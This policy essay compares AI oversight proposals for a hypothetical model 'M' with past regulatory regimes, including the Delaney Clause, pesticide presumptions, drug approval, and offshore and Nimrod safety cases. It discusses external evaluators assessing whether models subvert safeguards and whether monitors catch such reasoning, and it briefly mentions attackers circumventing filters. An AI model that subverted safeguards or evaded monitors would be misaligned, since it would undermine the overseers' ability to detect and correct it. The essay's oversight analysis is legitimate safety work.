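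California's SB 813 requires that an auditor's fee not depend on the result, but payment can still compromise the auditor's independence. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from M's developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, an unwelcome report in the first year could cost it the remaining $8 million. The regulator could remove most of this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and collecting the fee from the developer.

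On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that it had chosen itself. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is already close to the structure of a safety case. If Apollo were 95% confident in each claim, its confidence in all four would be about 81% if the claims were independent, and at least 80% even if they were not.

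METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader study. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and will see documents from its safety cases. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but some people may prefer an auditor that has not recently discussed a sale to the developer it audits.

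These arrangements are weaker than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

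Internal messages matter because a safety case contains only what its authors chose to include. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy may tell a colleague but never put it in a report. Without interviews or messages, an assessor would have to discover the fault from the data.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence for a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These are reasonable protections for honest assessors, but outsiders will still have to take some findings on trust, as they already do with OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which come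 from internal code that nobody else can run (InfoCom).

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. For M, that would mean checking that the filters described in the safety case are switched on.

The letter from the dismissed researchers also bears on access. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak and colleagues say they followed the rules then in force and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that it had found a breach of trust over sensitive information and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.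 An outsider can't tell who is right, but a dissent report is only useful if its author feels safe writing it, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less.

Government institutes such as the UK's AISI avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on developers' fees and can compare models from rival companies. But they depend on access, and AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Institutes also compete with the laboratories for the few people who can do this work. Wang, for example, led a team at AISI before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. A regulator for M might therefore have institute staff decide what to test and private specialists run some of the tests, with the law guaranteeing both groups access to the logs.

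### Whether safety cases harm reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects to the safety case format. He thinks writing a safety case harms people's reasoning because it invites advocacy, and he would rather have companies report on the risks. An engineer whose task is to show that M is safe will look for evidence that it is. She may explain away an odd test result that would have worried her a month earlier. After several drafts she may believe the case more firmly than the evidence warrants, which matters because she helps decide whether M needs another filter. Something similar happened with Britain's Nimrod aircraft, where a general assumption that the plane was safe anyway weakened the safety case.

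Defenders of safety cases can reply that assessors are free to require counter-arguments, such as OpenAI's dissent report or those of the outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend. Courts also rely on advocates, and work tolerably well because each side has one. This reply answers the objection fairly well for the reviewer, who reads both sides, but it helps the engineer less, since she still spends months arguing for one side.

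The reply also depends on the dissent being strong. If forty people write M's case over six months and one colleague has a week to attack it, the colleague will mostly find minor errors. The regulator could require a minimum budget for the dissent, say a tenth of what the developer spent on the case, and pay the dissenters a bonus for each serious defeater that the developer can't answer.

Under a presumption of danger, some advocacy is unavoidable because the developer has to persuade somebody. But the regulator could require the developer to record its own best estimate of M's risk before anyone starts drafting the safety case. If that estimate was $40 million a year and the estimate in the finished case is $14.5 million, the developer should be able to point to the evidence for the change.

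## What earlier bans, presumptions and safety-case regimes achieved

American and British regulators have used bans, presumptions of danger and safety cases for decades to regulate food, pesticides, medicines, oil platforms and military aircraft. Their records show fairly clearly what happens to each kind of rule when companies, courts and legislators put pressure on it. It is much harder to tell how many lives the rules saved, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

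### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before they could sell it. The Delaney Clause, part of the same law, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however little of it people would eat. A manufacturer can argue that an animal study was faulty, but if it accepts the study, it can't win approval by showing that the risk to people is negligible.

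This caused few problems while chemists could detect only fairly large traces of a substance and scientists knew of few chemicals that caused cancer. Over the next decades, instruments became thousands of times more sensitive, and laboratories fed hundreds of chemicals to rodents at the highest doses the animals could tolerate. The biochemists Bruce Ames and Lois Gold found that about half of these chemicals caused tumours. The clause therefore came to cover much smaller risks, although its wording stayed the same.

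In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because rats had developed bladder tumours on a diet that was 5% saccharin. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day for a comparable dose. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and diabetics were among those who protested. Congress blocked the ban within months, required a warning label instead, and kept renewing the arrangement. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a reaction in rats' urine that doesn't happen in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The case fits the cost comparison for M, under which a ban is hardest to defend when the product is safe and valuable.

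The FDA also tried to ignore trivial risks. It estimated that the lifetime risk of cancer from using the dye Orange No. 17 was at most one in 19 billion, and from Red No. 19 at most one in nine million. If all 240 million Americans had used both dyes all their lives, Orange No. 17 might have caused about a hundredth of one cancer and Red No. 19 about 27 cancers. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a nearly identical clause for colourings allowed no exception, so the FDA had to refuse both dyes.

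The clause also applied to some pesticide residues in processed food. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences warned that it could keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, whose main subject is offshore oil, the law professor Rena Steinzor (2011) treats this as a limit of one in a million and says that only one other American health, safety or environmental statute has a numerical limit of this kind.

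The original clause still covers additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its permission for Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

The clause has probably kept some dangerous substances out of food, and manufacturers presumably abandoned others without applying for approval. But the FDA could have refused the clearly dangerous ones anyway, under its general duty to approve only safe additives. The clause therefore made a difference mainly where the risk was small or doubtful.

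### The presumption against pesticides

The closest precedent for the invented rule about M is the Rebuttable Presumption Against Registration, a procedure that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1975. Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without registering it. The EPA presumed that a pesticide should lose its registration, or not get one, if it met any of several criteria, such as causing tumours in laboratory animals, causing genetic mutations or killing wildlife. The manufacturer had 45 days to respond and could ask for more. It could show that the EPA had misread the evidence, or that people and wildlife would not be exposed to enough of the pesticide to suffer significant harm. It could also argue that the benefits outweighed the risks, which M's developer may not do.

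Unlike the rule for M, the procedure let farmers go on using a pesticide during the review. Most of the pesticides were already in use, so their manufacturers had no reason to hurry. In December 1977 the EPA issued a presumption against ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that caused cancer in animals. Farmers were still injecting it into the soil almost six years later, in September 1983, when the EPA ordered an emergency stop because the chemical had turned up in groundwater in several states.

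The EPA opened several dozen of these reviews. Many ended in a compromise, such as ending a pesticide's use on some crops or requiring workers to wear protective clothing. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (1992), the economist Maureen Cropper and colleagues analysed the EPA's decisions on cancer-causing pesticides between 1975 and 1989. The agency was more likely to end a use if the risk was high and less likely if the use was valuable to farmers. Its decisions implied that it was willing to impose costs of about $35 million to prevent one case of cancer among the workers who applied the pesticides. It was also less likely to end a use if growers' groups had submitted comments, and more likely if environmental groups had. This suggests that the EPA's decisions depended partly on which groups commented, although some of the comments may have contained good evidence that the study's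 data missed.

The regulator also depended on studies that manufacturers had paid for. In 1976 the FDA discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest testing companies in the country, had faked animal studies. Many pesticide registrations relied on its work, so the EPA had to find out which still had any valid supporting evidence. A jury convicted three of the company's former managers in 1983.

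Manufacturers complained that the public treated a presumption as a verdict. In 1978 Congress told the EPA not to start a review without a validated test or other significant evidence of danger. In 1985 the EPA replaced the procedure with Special Review, which gave it more freedom to consider people's likely exposure to a pesticide before starting a review. The new name dropped the word "presumption", but whoever wanted to keep a pesticide registered still had the burden of persuasion. M's developer would probably make the same complaint as the manufacturers, since its customers might not distinguish "presumed dangerous" from "dangerous".

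The presumption by itself seems to have achieved little. The EPA could already cancel registrations, and it used its emergency powers to stop the fumigant. But the triggers forced it to look at pesticides that had been on sale for years, and some of the restrictions that followed presumably protected farm workers.

### Drug approval after 1962

Under a 1938 law, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

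Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market under the older, weaker drug law, although the case is usually cited as an argument for strict approval. The older law worked because one official was willing to keep objecting. Later in 1962, Congress changed the default so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it, and required companies to show with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked.

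The clearest result came from drugs already on sale. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and judged just over 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing these for years and would probably have continued without the new law.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 reform. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the reform and that other countries had also seen declines. Some of the missing drugs may also have had little value.

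Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, show that delaying a drug could harm patients or protect them. British doctors could prescribe the beta blocker propranolol for high blood pressure years before the FDA approved that use in 1976, and some Americans probably died because of the delay. Another beta blocker, practolol, became available in Britain in 1970, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes. Americans avoided this harm because practolol never went on sale in the United States.

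In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, who worked to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away no more than 56,000, even on very pessimistic assumptions. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their figures. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems to help, while deadlines may do some harm as well as good. A legislature that gave testers 30 days with M should expect them to make some decisions just before the deadline that they would rather have postponed.

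### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again a few weeks before the explosion. Steinzor reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". The inspectors had missed several obvious faults. They worked for the Department of Energy, which was also supposed to promote the oil industry.

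The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 required every installation to have a safety case accepted by HSE. Existing installations could keep operating while HSE examined theirs, but after November 1995 none could operate without an accepted safety case. The burden of proof was therefore on the company, and unlike the EPA's presumption, the regulations set a deadline for meeting it.

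A typical safety case for a medium-sized platform is now 390 to 610 pages long. The industry's usual ceiling for each worker's risk of death is one in 1,000 a year. At that level of risk, a platform with 200 workers would have one death every five years on average. A company below the ceiling must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Steinzor considers these standards too lax for the United States. She objects that HSE values a life at £1 million, or about $1.6 million, whereas the EPA was using $8.8 million. But she also reports that HSE generally multiplies its figure by six before judging a precaution too expensive. That comes to about $9.5 million, so on this point the British standard may be no weaker than the American one.

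Her objection to secrecy is stronger. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may see the whole safety case, so outsiders can't check its quality. HSE also reduced its own checks in 2005. Companies now have to review a safety case every five years instead of three, and an accepted one lasts for the life of the installation unless something changes.

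### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a very hot pipe fitted in about 1969. Modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had added to the danger.

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review of the accident, and its summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among them. The review found that the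 company had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. That seems likely, because the danger was a fuel leak next to a hot pipe, which an engineer could recognise by looking. The people involved didn't look hard because the Nimrod had flown for over 30 years and they assumed it was safe anyway. The physicist Richard Feynman had warned against this reasoning after the Challenger disaster. In a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote, he said a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe may still cause one next time, unless somebody fully understands it.

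Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, blamed a culture of "paper safety". The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. He found similar faults in other military safety cases, which consultants made long partly to justify their invoices. These safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether the company had followed the procedure but not whether its argument was right. Cullen had heard many of the same complaints from railway witnesses a few years earlier while investigating a train crash.

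Yet Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable if used properly. He recommended that the armed services write short ones themselves, with the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft were safe. In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later rejected the change to risk cases.

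The Nimrod's design flaws were decades old, and nobody had found them before 2002, when the ministry first required safety cases for military aircraft. This weakens the claim, often made by critics, that the Nimrod proves safety cases do harm. Still, the people who prepared its safety case missed their best chance to prevent the accident. The safety case may also have made matters worse, because officials might have taken a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 more seriously if they hadn't just been told that the aircraft was safe.

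### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. Some experts then wanted the United States to adopt Britain's safety-case system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who had advised the presidential commission on the spill, opposed this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates".

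Peter Wilkinson, who had helped HSE develop the offshore regime, objected in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gave no source and that the published North Sea data don't support her. He was defending his own work, but he seems to be right about this. In a mailing-list discussion called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) herself described it as "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their methods of regulation. She noted that Britain had an unusually good record on workplace safety long before it had safety cases.

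Steinzor compared American and European waters for the three years before the spill, using figures from the drilling industry's trade association. The table combines the years where possible.

| Drilling, 2007 to 2009 | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 113 million | 106 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Recorded injuries and deaths per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Accidents requiring time off work, per 200,000 hours, in each year | 0.28, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.41, 0.27, 0.30 |

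The measures conflict. European waters had fewer recorded injuries, but about one and a half times the American rate of accidents serious enough to require at least time off work. Perhaps European doctors are quicker to send injured people home. The apparently large difference in deaths could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had been identical, Europe would still have had no more than one of the six deaths about one time in eight. Companies supplied the figures voluntarily and nobody audited them. The European figures also include Norway and other countries with their own rules. Steinzor concluded only that the two records differed less than admirers of the British system would expect, which is fair.

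Even perfect injury data would not settle the question, because a worker who slips on an oily deck tells a regulator little about the chance of an explosion. Supporters point out that the British sector had no disaster like Piper Alpha in the years that followed. Suppose that without safety cases such a disaster would happen once in 25 years on average. The chance of having none in the 18 years from 1993 to 2011 would then be

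e^(−18/25) ≈ 49%

so that record is almost no evidence for the regime. Even 33 years without a disaster would happen by luck about a quarter of the time.

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they can cause explosions and happen much more often. Energy Voice (2025) reports that Craig Wiggins, head of an offshore safety body, described a recent "plateau" in British offshore safety and a worsening trend in leaks. This suggests that safety cases don't keep improving safety indefinitely, though it doesn't show whether leaks would have been more common under another system.

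The most detailed evidence comes from HSE, which inspected 100 offshore installations operating under safety cases and reported in 2007 that more than half were in poor physical condition. The ventilation systems that keep gas and smoke out of the compartments where workers shelter in an emergency failed to some degree in 64% of HSE's tests. Some companies had written vague performance standards, without figures such as how fast a valve must close, and had copied them from one installation to another. Managers relied on written risk assessments to make up for corroded equipment.

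Steinzor reasonably treats the report as strong evidence against the regime, but it also shows that the regulator found and published the faults. Safety that exists only on paper can also occur under regimes that don't use safety cases. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, written under American rules, discussed effects on walruses, which don't live there.

In favour of safety cases, Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for HSE that found good support for the view that they had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review was about perceived benefits, and managers who have worked hard on a safety case may well want to believe that it was useful.

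Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although all three work on them at the University of York. They add that the same is true of most safety measures. Evidence is hard to gather because nobody will build the same platform twice to compare methods, and companies rarely publish their safety cases. A safety case also takes money and engineers' time from something else, so they think researchers need to find out whether it does more good than the alternatives, and in which circumstances, rather than simply whether it works.

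Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past experience. Civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme both have excellent records under such rules. Wilkinson replies that the Navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas oil companies run many kinds of installation with different risks. He also thinks she neglects the regulator, whose job is to challenge the company's argument. Leveson answers that few governments can afford a regulator good enough to do this. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

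Like Ryan Greenblatt, she worries that arguing for safety biases the people who do it, and she thinks reviewers share the bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) acknowledges this risk but says a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case listed the fatal hazard, but it failed because nobody finished the analysis and the people paid to check the case didn't read it.

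### How far this experience applies to AI

Model M has something in common with the product in each of these regimes, and differs from it in a way that matters.

| Regime | Where M resembles it | Where M differs |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Better testing will find dangerous abilities in more and more models, so a fixed trigger covers more of them | The rat studies exaggerated saccharin's danger to people, whereas tests of M may understate its danger |
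| Presumption against pesticides | The company pays for most of the evidence | A pesticide remains the same chemical during a six-year review |
| Drug approval | A short trial has to predict years of use | A drug mainly endangers the patients who take it, and doctors can test it on volunteers against a placebo |
| Offshore safety cases | Systems differ too much for one detailed rulebook | Gas does not look for a way past the safety valve, but attackers do look for a way past M's filters |
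| The Nimrod's safety case | A clean record tempts people to assume safety | An engineer could have seen the flaw by inspecting the aircraft |

These regulators could also learn from past accidents. HSE told offshore companies that the precautionary principle was very unlikely to apply to them, because the hazards of their industry were "well understood". The hazards of M are not. Leveson's argument for detailed rules is also weaker for AI, because aviation's rules came from decades of investigating crashes. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence, but they involved earlier models in badly isolated tests. For now, an AI regulator has to rely on indirect evidence of harm, as the FDA relied on tests in rats, and should expect some of it to be misleading. That is a reason to let developers challenge a trigger with evidence about how it works, which the makers of saccharin could not do.

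AI systems also lack the stable designs of offshore platforms. A platform stands in the same place for decades, so reviewing its safety case every five years is at least defensible. If M's developer updated it every month, 60 updates would pass between five-year reviews. HSE's inspections also found steel equipment that no longer matched its written description, and M's safeguards could weaken much faster than steel once people start sharing ways around them. The six-month limit in M's safety case is therefore a better model for AI than the offshore rule.

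Expert inspectors may be easier to provide than the American offshore figures suggest, because there are few frontier developers. Suppose ten companies each release five models a year, and 20 specialists spend a month on each model. That takes 1,000 months of work, or about 83 full-time specialists, which is fewer than Norway employed for its oil platforms. Paying them would be a small expense for a government, but hiring them would be harder because the laboratories want the same people and can offer far more money.

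HSE's inspectors could close a ventilation damper and see whether it sealed. M's inspectors can check that its filters are switched on, but they can't inspect M's internals to see whether it would stay on its task in a situation nobody has tested. An AI regulator could easily end up in the position of a European regulator Leveson describes, who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complicated for his staff to understand. When she asked how he knew the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

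After Piper Alpha, Britain took safety inspection away from the department that promoted the oil industry. The lesson about who should employ inspectors applies whatever the technology. Anthropic's draft bill would give the power to seek an order against M to the Department of Commerce, whose main purpose is to help American business grow.
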